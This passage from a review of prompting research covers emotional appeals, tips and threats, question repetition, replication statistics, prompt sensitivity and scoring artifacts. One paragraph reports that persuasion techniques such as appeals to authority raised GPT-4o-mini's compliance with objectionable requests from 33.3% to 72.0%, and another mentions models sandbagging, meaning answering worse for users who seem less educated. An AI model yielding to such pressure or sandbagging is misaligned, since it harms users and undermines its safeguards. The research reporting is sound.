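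Taking the best of 11 appeals also inflates the result. If none of the appeals had any effect and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 11 would still be about 3 points above the average. A fair test would use one set of questions to choose the appeal and a separate set to score it.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, recalculated the BIG-Bench result using the average appeal and found a relative improvement of 4.42%, which is less than half a point on the 100-point scale. This figure covers only the prompts written by people, which are closer to what a user would write. With the program's prompts, the average appeal still doubled the score, though from a very low start. On an easier set of tasks without solved examples, the average appeal slightly lowered GPT-4's accuracy,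 from 80.75% to 78.96%.

Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to rate GPT-4's answers to open-ended questions, and ratings were 10.9% higher on average when the prompt included an emotional appeal. Appeals may improve how answers read, but that is separate from whether they raise accuracy.

In a larger and more recent test, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's own happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question in six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed very little. On GSM8K's school word problems, four models scored between 1.8 points below the baseline and 0.45 points above it. "I am extremely afraid" had much the same effect on medical questions as "I am afraid", and sentences written by people worked no differently from those written by GPT-4o. The effects were larger on questions about social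 situations, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

The researchers then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. This gave modest gains that were more reliable than those from using any one emotion for every question. The program may have succeeded where Zheng and colleagues failed to predict the best role because it could learn from each benchmark's training questions and the model's results on them for all six emotions. A program choosing among six neutral sentences might do just as well, so the results don't establish that emotion caused the gains.

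### Tips and threats

Offering a model money or threatening it could in principle improve its answers, even though it receives no tip and suffers no harm, because the training text may contain better answers where more was at stake. The Wharton report *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* tested both approaches on difficult benchmarks. Neither significantly improved the results, according to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Results on some individual questions changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which ones.

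This could explain why such tricks are popular. Someone who adds a $100 tip to a failed request and gets a good answer has seen a real change, but the tip would have made answers to other questions, which that person never tested, worse. The same team found similar differences on individual questions when it compared polite and commanding prompts.

Social pressure can greatly affect whether a model complies with a request. In another Wharton study, classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, raised the share of objectionable requests that GPT-4o-mini fulfilled from 33.3% to 72.0%. The model was able to answer those requests but had been trained to refuse them. Errors on hard physics questions usually come from a lack of knowledge or a mistake in the working, which pressure doesn't fix.

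### Repeating the question

Repeating a question could plausibly raise accuracy because what a language model computes for each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the earlier question about Mia's pens, the model can't use "How many pens are left?" when it processes "A pack holds 12 pens", because the question comes later. If the prompt contains the whole text twice, the model can use all of the first copy, including its last sentence, when it processes each token of the second.

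Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran 112 experiments on 14 datasets to test the effect of adding "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question. When OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered directly, it gained an average of 3.8 points on arithmetic questions and 2.5 on commonsense questions. When it was asked to reason, the gains were 2.2 and 1.2 points. ChatGPT improved in 71% of its experiments, but its direct answers got worse on several datasets where it was already writing out its reasoning unasked. Two or three copies of the question worked best, and further copies lowered accuracy.

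Other studies of repeated questions have had mixed results. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested five models on questions about a passage, with the question appearing one, three or five times in the prompt. Accuracy rose by up to 6% for some models, but the study found no significant improvement overall.

The most favourable results for repetition come from three Google researchers, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025). In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, they repeated the entire prompt, including any answer options, and told the models not to reason. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, but if repetition had no effect, only about seven tests would reach it, split between gains and losses.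 Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gain came from the repeated text.

Half of the 70 tests used conditions that favour repetition. In 21 of them, the answer options came before the question, so the model processed the options without the question as context. Another 14 used two tasks that the researchers designed to show the benefit. One task was to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it from 21% to 97%. The gains were smaller on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the question came first.

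When the prompt asked the models to think step by step, repeating it significantly raised accuracy in 5 of 28 tests, lowered it in 1 and made no significant difference in the other 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating the question. Repetition is therefore most useful for a model that has to answer without reasoning first, such as one sorting thousands of messages, and probably helps little with a model that always reasons. It doesn't lengthen the reply and usually adds no noticeable delay, but it doubles the text the model has to process, which matters for long documents.

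### A replication of five techniques

These studies used different questions and models, so their results are hard to compare. Vaugrante and colleagues tested expert roles, emotional appeals and re-reading under the same conditions, along with "Let's think step by step" and a claim about the user's education. The education claim comes from Perez and colleagues (2022), who reported that models give worse answers to people who seem uneducated, a behaviour they called sandbagging.

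The replication used 150 questions from each of five benchmarks. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA test everyday knowledge, NumGLUE tests arithmetic, and ScienceQA tests school science. The fifth is a set of cognitive reflection tests, trick questions where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The researchers picked the questions by hand because many benchmark items were ambiguous, incomplete or wrong. They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 in June 2024, at temperature 0.

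The table gives the average across all models and benchmarks. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the addition had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Addition to the prompt | Average change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0 | 0.80 |
| Expert role | +1 | 0.21 |
| Emotional appeal | +1 | 0.74 |
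| Biography of a highly educated user | −1 | 0.20 |
| Biography of a poorly educated user | −1 | 0.27 |

Re-reading was the exception. It significantly improved the results of both Llama 3 models, but not those of the other four models, among which Claude 3 Opus had the largest gain, at 2 points. One of those four was GPT-3.5, for which Xu, Tao and colleagues had reported gains.

These figures and the recalculated 4.42% all come from the 2024 preprint. The journal version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), adds two older models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a technique called Rephrase-and-Respond. It again reports almost no significant differences.

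The replication also has weaknesses. Its baseline asked models to put the final answer after a marker but let them write anything before it. GPT-4o's baseline replies averaged 531 characters, which is ample room for reasoning, and a baseline that already includes reasoning can hide the gain from asking for it. It may also hide a gain from re-reading, because Leviathan and colleagues found little benefit from repetition once models reasoned. The results for roles and emotional appeals are less affected, since most people would use them with models that are free to reason.

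The test of expert roles also differed from the original. *ExpertPrompting* claimed that a judge rated its answers better, while the replication measured accuracy. The preprint misreads the re-reading study, criticising it for using only 112 tasks. The study ran 112 experiments, each on a whole dataset, and GSM8K alone has 1,319 questions.

### How many questions a test needs

The largest gain from "Let's think step by step" in the replication was 8.67 points, for Llama 3-70B on CommonsenseQA, but it was not significant (p = 0.14). On 150 questions, that is a difference of 13 answers, and the reported statistics fit scores of 95 and 108 correct (63.3% and 72.0%). The formula used earlier for a six-point gain, which treats the two runs as independent samples, gives a 95% margin of error of about ±10.5 points here, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 19.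 An emotional appeal produced a gain of the same size for Llama 3-8B, also not significant. One result was significant, a drop of 11.33 points when Llama 3-70B reasoned step by step on StrategyQA. But with six models and five benchmarks, there were 30 such comparisons for each technique, and one or two of them should be significant by chance.

The published statistics appear to come from a test for independent samples, although both prompts used the same questions. A paired test, such as McNemar's, looks only at the questions where the two prompts gave different results. If b answers improved and c got worse, the difference is significant when

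(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84

The same 13-answer difference is significant if 20 answers improved and 7 got worse (169/27, or about 6.3), but not if 40 improved and 27 got worse (169/67, or about 2.5). A study should report both counts because the totals alone don't show whether the difference is significant.

The same reasoning gives the approximate number of questions a paired test needs. Let d be the share of questions on which one prompt is right and the other wrong, and write the gain as a fraction, so that 3 points is 0.03. Each question contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the comparison, and the standard error of the average is about √(d/n) for n questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% threshold, the gain must be 2.8 standard errors, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80%. Squaring and rearranging gives

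n = 7.84 × d / gain²

If the prompts differ on 10% of questions and the true gain is 3 percentage points, the number of questions needed to detect it, n, is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 870. Detecting a gain of 1 percentage point would take 7,840 questions.

Turning the formula round gives the smallest gain that a paired test of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Number of questions | Prompts differ on 10% of questions | Prompts differ on 20% of questions |
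|---|---|---|
| 150 (one benchmark in the replication) | 7.2 points | 10.2 points |
| 750 (all five benchmarks, one model) | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 2,410 (Zheng and colleagues, one model) | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |

The replication is therefore good evidence against large, general gains from roles and emotional appeals, but it can't rule out a gain of a point or two in a particular model. Zheng and colleagues had a better chance of detecting small effects and still found no role that helped significantly.

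A small trial is enough to estimate d, the share of questions on which two prompts differ. If they differ on 20 of 100 questions, confirming a 3-point gain will take about 1,740 questions. With only 200 labelled examples, the test can reliably detect gains of about 9 points or more. If the observed difference is smaller, the shorter prompt is a reasonable choice.

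## How much do results depend on wording and layout?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when a user rewords a question without changing its meaning. The user would normally expect the same answer. Prompt sensitivity also affects comparisons between models, because benchmarks usually put every question into a single template, and a different template might favour a different model.

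Even a prompt without solved examples contains many arbitrary details, such as whether the answer options carry letters or numbers and whether the instruction comes before or after the text. Solved examples add more, such as their order and the character that separates them. Published estimates of how much such details matter range from almost nothing to 76 percentage points, mainly because researchers measure different things and score answers differently.

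### Spread, standard deviation and rank correlation

Suppose three models take the same test under four templates that mean the same thing, with these invented scores.

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Average | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 82% | 60% | 75% | 22 points | 8.8 points |
| B | 74% | 72% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 2 points | 0.7 points |
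| C | 70% | 75% | 69% | 70% | 71% | 6 points | 2.3 points |

The spread is the gap between the best and worst template. It is easy to understand, but a single odd template can determine it, and testing more templates can only widen it. The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average. For model A it is

√((5² + 3² + 7² + 15²) / 4) = 8.8

Rank correlation shows whether the templates put the models in the same order. For two templates, Spearman's version is

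ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Templates 1 and 3 both rank the models A, B, C, so ρ is 1. Template 2 ranks them A, C, B and template 4 ranks them B, C, A, so ρ is −1. The average over all six pairs of templates is 0, though leaving out template 4 would raise it to 0.67. A low figure isn't always a cause for concern, because two models half a point apart may swap places by chance.

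### The early measurements

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, reviews the best-known figures, which date from 2023 and 2024. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. One template might start with "Question:" and another with "QUESTION -". The largest gap in accuracy they found between layouts with the same meaning was 76 points, which is a poor guide to the effect of a typical layout change.

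In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions given to 20 models on 39 tasks, running over 6.5 million evaluations. Rewording changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a ranking based on one template could change with another.

Cao and colleagues (2024) found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst score was 9.38%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a higher average score than the 7-billion version, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), Cao and colleagues looked for the best and worst wording of each request separately. This usually gives a larger gap than comparing two fixed templates, because a wording that fails on one request may succeed on the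 next.

### How scoring can exaggerate sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates labelled the options with letters or numbers, and some prescribed a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]". Some templates for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, imitated a quiz show or a crime story.

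Common scoring methods can mark right answers wrong. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual scoring program compared the probabilities of the option letters and ignored what the model would have written. If the template leads the model to reply "I have chosen option B", the most likely next token is "I". The letters share the small probability that remains, and a wrong letter may score highest. On NarrativeQA, the program counted words in common with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years".

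Hua and colleagues compared these methods with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge's school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. With so little variation across 12 templates, the best and worst can't have been more than about 2.5 points apart.

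The judge also made the rankings of models more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
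| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | not available | not available | 0.81 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of figures, which on the multiple-choice benchmarks cover only the four open models because the usual scoring wasn't available for the commercial ones. Adding commercial models raises the correlation, probably because a much stronger model will rank first with almost any template. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open models was still only 0.50 with the judge, so their order often differed between templates.

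On MATH, the usual scoring was as stable as the language-model judge because it used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. Stable scoring therefore doesn't require a language model, as long as the method recognises a right answer in any form. The multiple-choice comparison also changed both the scorer and the material scored, since the judge used whole replies and the usual method used probabilities. A simple program that searched the replies for the chosen option might have done nearly as well.

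The effect also appeared in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, where using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average from 37% to 56%. The scoring method may therefore have inflated some of the early measurements too, although Hua and colleagues didn't rescore those studies.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a similar problem in their own scoring program, which accepted a reply only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. When they asked five small models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy was 14.2%, well below chance. Average accuracy rose to 75.5% when they rescored the same replies with a program that looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is".

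How much scoring matters depends on the task. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how far the gap between two models moves when the wording changes. In the invented table, model A goes from leading B by 9 points to trailing by 13, so the gap moves by 22 points. For questions about small networks, the median movement was 25 points when they read the answer from the first token and 5 when they read it after the marker "ANSWER:". For questions about molecules and music, changing where they read the answer made almost no difference.

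### What better scoring leaves unsolved

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that layout had a large effect. They asked five models to classify news items by topic and film-review sentences by sentiment. In one template, the instruction and the list of labels came before the text, and only a request for the answer followed it. This lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points in all ten combinations of model and task, compared with three templates that kept the instruction next to the question. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on news items fell from 74.7% to 27.6%. The same change shifted accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks by −6.3 to +4.3 points.

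The researchers suggest that a model may treat a single sentence as something to continue if the instruction is too far away. They didn't test this. They also describe rescoring only for the step-by-step prompts, so part of the loss may come from replies the scoring program couldn't read. Until someone checks, it's worth trying the instruction in both positions when using a small model to sort short texts.

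Model size predicted stability poorly. Among ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion weights, the correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark. On film reviews, Phi-4-mini had a spread of 8 points, while Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice as large, had a spread of 50.

An LLM judge is also a model with a prompt, so its verdicts can change with the wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five wordings of the evaluation prompt. The models changed rank in 43% of comparisons between prompts when the task was to check factual answers against a passage, but their ranking never changed in a test of open-ended conversation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two versions of a prompt that asks which of two replies is better. The preferred reply changed in 5 of 20 cases, but the test covered only ten questions with two judges.

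Hua and colleagues kept the judging prompt the same for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so their results don't show how stable the judge would be under other wordings. To check the judge's accuracy against people, they had three students judge the same 3,600 replies, and the students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 overall and 0.67 on NarrativeQA.

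### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

Two templates can give nearly the same accuracy but different right answers. Here is an invented test of ten questions.

| | Right with template 1 | Wrong with template 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right with template 2 | 4 questions | 2 questions |
| Wrong with template 2 | 3 questions | 1 question |

The model answers 70% of the ten questions correctly with template 1 and 60% with template 2, but changing the template changes whether it is right on five of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore suggests reporting three figures: the share of questions the model gets right under every wording (40% in this test), its average accuracy across wordings (65%), and the share it gets right under at least one wording (90%). The lowest figure matters most to someone who can't control how users phrase their questions.

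Hua and colleagues found the same pattern when they had people check the answers. For each benchmark, students judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
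| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability. That is fair for benchmark averages, but someone with a single hard question can't rely on that stability. On nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The figures also count questions that the model got wrong every time as stable.

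Sadrieh measured how much of this variation depends on the combination of template and question. For each question, the thesis takes the gap between the best and worst template and averages these gaps, which gives the local span. The global span is the gap between the best and worst template over the whole test. Then

interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

In the ten-question example, the local span is 50 points and the global span is 10, so the fraction is 80%. If one template were always best and another always worst, the fraction would be 0%.

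The fraction averaged 54% across 11 test datasets and four models that Sadrieh had trained further. It exceeded 70% on tasks such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best ending for a passage, it was 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. In the Qwen3 series, the fraction fell from 66% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 41% for the one with 8 billion.

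Comparing only the best and worst templates therefore misses about half of the variation in these models. The fraction would be close to 100% in a large test if templates changed answers at random, so a high fraction doesn't mean that anyone can predict which template suits which question.

The scoring in the thesis is also open to Hua and colleagues' objection, because it measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer, so a right answer in other words loses marks. Sadrieh chose this scoring because, the thesis argues, comparing the probabilities of the options can hide sensitivity: the right option may remain the most probable even when the model would write something else. Hua and colleagues found that comparing probabilities exaggerates sensitivity. Both can be right, because Sadrieh's models were trained on short, direct answers, while ordinary chat models often begin a reply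 with other words.

Separating the effect of wording from ordinary variation between attempts requires more than one answer per template. Meincke and colleagues repeated every question 100 times when they compared "Please" with "I order you to". For GPT-4o, results differed between the two openings by 22 points or more on at least 20 of the 198 questions. If wording had no effect and the attempts were independent, one would expect fewer than one such question. They couldn't say why one opening worked better on particular questions.

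The pass threshold also affected their comparison of polite and commanding prompts. For GPT-4o-mini, the polite prompt led by about 6 points when passing a question required at least 51 correct answers in 100 tries. With thresholds of 90 or 100, there was no significant difference. The researchers made 36 comparisons between prompts without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this single lead is weak evidence that politeness helps.

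Their finding that the models barely beat guessing at the strictest threshold should also be read with care. They compared the share of passed questions with 25%, the chance of guessing one answer correctly. But passing a question at that threshold took 100 correct answers in a row, which someone guessing would almost never achieve, so even a low score is far better than guessing.

### Why equivalent prompts give different answers

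A language model has no separate step that reduces a prompt to its meaning. It processes the tokens, and two prompts with the same meaning contain different tokens. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined what happens to this difference inside the model. If h is the model's internal state and p the probability of the right answer as the next token, then for two similar prompts, approximately,

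|difference in log p| ≤ ‖gradient of log p‖ × ‖difference in h‖

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the state affects the answer. The two prompts are guaranteed to give nearly the same probability only if the product on the right is small.

Liu and Chu found that equivalent prompts moved apart as they passed through Llama-3.2-3B, whereas pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of an image classifier. The distance between the prompts' states grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the product grew with it. When the researchers made the two states identical at one layer, sensitivity fell.

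This explains why a difference is possible but doesn't predict its size. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it relies on an approximation that works best when the states are close together. The largest model in the study had 4 billion weights.

In all but two of the models, the template also accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. This fits the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues describe. Whether the next token is a letter or a word such as "I" depends mostly on the template, so a method that uses only that token will be very sensitive to the template.

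Liu and Chu found that spelling mistakes changed the model's internal state more than changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation did, and that replacing words with synonyms changed it least. A likely explanation is the way text is split into tokens. A common word such as "explains" may be a single token, while "expkains" has to be split into unusual fragments.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of typing errors by putting one in 10% of the words. On GSM8K's school word problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean text, 70.6% when they replaced letters with neighbouring keys and 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. It scored 84.0% when they added "um" or "you know". Across 4,160 cases, the more a change broke words into unfamiliar tokens, the more likely a right answer was to become wrong.

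Their test of whether the broken-up text's extra length could explain the losses is less convincing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% on 500 problems padded with neutral words, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The large losses on GSM8K also involve more than wording. Most of the failures came from damaged numbers, and the correct number is rarely clear from context, so some of the altered prompts may have asked a different question.

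### The study of 132,000 prompts

The largest recent study is *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 12,000 instructions, including requests for code, stories and calculations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered every prompt, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

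Instructions with higher average scores had more consistent scores across their 11 wordings. The fitted line was

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

and it accounted for 70% of the differences in average score. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the link is arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 35, the single failure lowers the average to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16.

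The study's results also reflect more than sensitivity to wording. Some variants were paraphrases or changes of style, but others added irrelevant stories, typing errors, or vague phrases such as "roughly" and "if applicable", which can change what the user is asking for. The judge still compared all 11 answers with the original instruction. It was also told to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences, which probably made the answers look less consistent than they were.

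Xie and colleagues found that the stable, high-scoring prompts more often contained technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They built a program that adds such wording and tested it on 2,000 samples per task.

| Task | Average score, before and after | Standard deviation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
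| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Health questions | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The rewritten prompts gave more consistent answers in every area, but the answers got worse in creative writing and slightly worse on health questions. In one example, the program turned a request for a Python function that sorts a list into a request for one that uses a particular method, QuickSort. The answers then vary less because the task is narrower. This is useful if the user wanted QuickSort, but Python's built-in function might have served a beginner better.

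### Tests on newer models

Rewording seems to have little effect on the accuracy of the strongest models of 2026. *CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems, such as the number of ways to arrange a set of objects, with each problem written in a standard template and in a natural rewrite. A solver program checked that both versions described the same problem. GPT-5.5's score fell by only 0.76% when it had to get both versions right. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were less consistent, although each scored about the same on the two versions separately.

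Typing errors still cause trouble. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

| Model | Clean text | Wrong keys in 10% of words | Swapped letters in 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on high | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |

When one word in ten was mistyped by hitting a wrong key, GPT-5.4 lost 9 points with reasoning off and 15 with reasoning on, so reasoning didn't prevent the loss. With 400 questions, it is uncertain whether reasoning made the loss worse. Most people would leave fewer typos than this in a prompt.

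A tool such as a calculator or a database returns the same result however the prompt is worded, but the wording can still affect whether the model uses it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave Qwen3-8B a tool for counting the heavy atoms in a molecule and asked for the count in five different wordings. The model used the tool and answered correctly with four of them. With the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

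Across six open models, tools greatly raised accuracy on the molecule questions but made comparisons between models less stable. The median gap between two models moved by 17 points across the five wordings when the models had to call the tool, and by 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. The models wrote these calls as plain lines of text. In the models tested with their built-in format for calling tools, the researchers found no increase in instability on these questions. Developers can therefore reduce the instability by using that format, or by running the tool themselves when every question needs it.

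### Remedies and their costs

For a benchmark, the simplest remedy is to average over several templates. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of s, the error from having tested only n of them is about

s / √n

If the standard deviation across templates is 5 points, reducing this error to 1 point takes 25 templates, and 25 times as many answers as a single run. A design that needs fewer answers gives each question a randomly chosen template and uses the same choice for every model. This estimates the same average from one answer per question, though it doesn't show which templates give poor results. Neither design makes the model more consistent for its users.

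The best way to summarize scores across templates depends on how people will use the model. The average is suitable for ranking models. For a public chatbot, a suitable measure is the score on the worst template or the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording. A developer who will choose one template and keep it can use the best score, if it comes from a held-out set.

Voting can make individual answers more consistent. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) turns each input into several differently worded questions and combines the answers. This averages out the effect of the wording, which self-consistency can't do because it repeats one prompt. Both methods still return a wrong answer when the model makes the same mistake in most of its replies, and both require running the model several times, so voting makes most sense for a few important questions. A user can do something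 similar by asking a question in two or three ways and checking the answer carefully if the replies differ.

Training on paraphrases changes the model, so users pay nothing extra per question. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, using several human-written templates per dataset, and tested them on tasks not used in training. Simply mixing the templates improved average accuracy the most but didn't reliably make answers to the same question more consistent.

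One reason may be that different templates change the model's weights in conflicting ways during training. For 57% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates produced opposite changes, and averaging the changes reduced their size by about a fifth. Sadrieh therefore tried keeping only the increases or only the decreases for each weight, whichever had the larger total. In the two small models, where training could change all the weights, this nearly halved the variation between templates with little loss of accuracy.

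The method requires access to the model's weights, so people who use a commercial model through a chat window or a programming interface can't apply it themselves. It also requires enough memory to store a separate set of changes for every template. A single training run with several templates took six to ten hours, using one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the larger ones.

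Accuracy lost to typing errors in a prompt can be hard to recover. Zhu and colleagues tried spell-checking, asking the model to repair the text, using a stronger model for the repair, and chain-of-thought prompting, but none of these consistently restored accuracy. Correcting typing errors before sending the prompt, especially in numbers, is safer and takes less work.

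## What can still be gained by changing the prompt of a current model?

Most well-known prompting techniques date from 2020 to 2024. Some made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, which is probably why asking a model to reason step by step now helps less than it did. Others give the model information it can't get any other way, such as the arguments a function has to accept, and even a very capable model needs that.

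### How techniques age

Rudyk and colleagues asked six models to write 218 Python functions from real software projects and ran each function's tests on the result. The models came in three pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same company. Every model received a plain request and four longer versions of it. The first version added two examples of an input and the right output, and the second asked the model to think step by step. The third, called contrastive chain-of-thought, combined the first two and added wrong explanations, which the researchers made by shuffling the names and numbers in correct ones. The fourth asked for step-by-step reasoning written as code.

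The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over three runs. It covers the 195 functions that remained after the researchers dropped those with missing or cut-off code.

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | With wrong explanations | Reasoning as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9% | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 | −1.4 |
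| Qwen2 7B | 36.9% | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7% | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7% | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 | −1.7 |

In the GPT pair, the gain from examples fell from 4.3 points to 1.2, but the contrastive prompt helped the newer model as much as the older one. In Rudyk and colleagues' figures, examples lowered Qwen2's score and raised Qwen2.5's by less than a point, which doesn't support their conclusion that Qwen models continue to benefit substantially from prompting techniques. The Mistral pair is hard to interpret because the newer model is also about 17 times as large.

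The differences are also small for a test of this size. By the earlier formula for paired tests, 195 questions can reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more if two prompts differ on 10% of the questions, and no gain in the table is that large. The researchers did no significance tests. When they reran three prompts from an earlier study on the same functions with GPT-4o, its scores were 6.5 points lower on average, a bigger change than any technique produced. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the study is evidence about how the techniques aged between two generations of models that are now both old.

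An earlier study of software tasks, *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It tested 11 published methods for writing, translating and summarising code on GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Many of the methods had been built around ChatGPT-3.5. The gains were often smaller than the original papers had reported, and some methods made the results worse. With o1-mini, a plain request usually did better than an elaborate one. The researchers found that the wording of a prompt mattered less than accurate information and reliable feedback, such as the result of running the code.

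### Supplying what the model can't know

The study that Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated allows a direct comparison between adding phrases to a prompt and adding information. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a prompt, with three models on 221 functions. One of the tasks was "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format."

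| Addition | In the example task | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (the function's name and arguments) | `hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)` | Significant gain |
| Two examples | 4523 and 3600 should give 01:15:23+01:00 | Significant gain in two of the three models |
| Persona | A developer who follows best coding practices | Not significant |
| Request to reason | Think carefully, step by step | Not significant |
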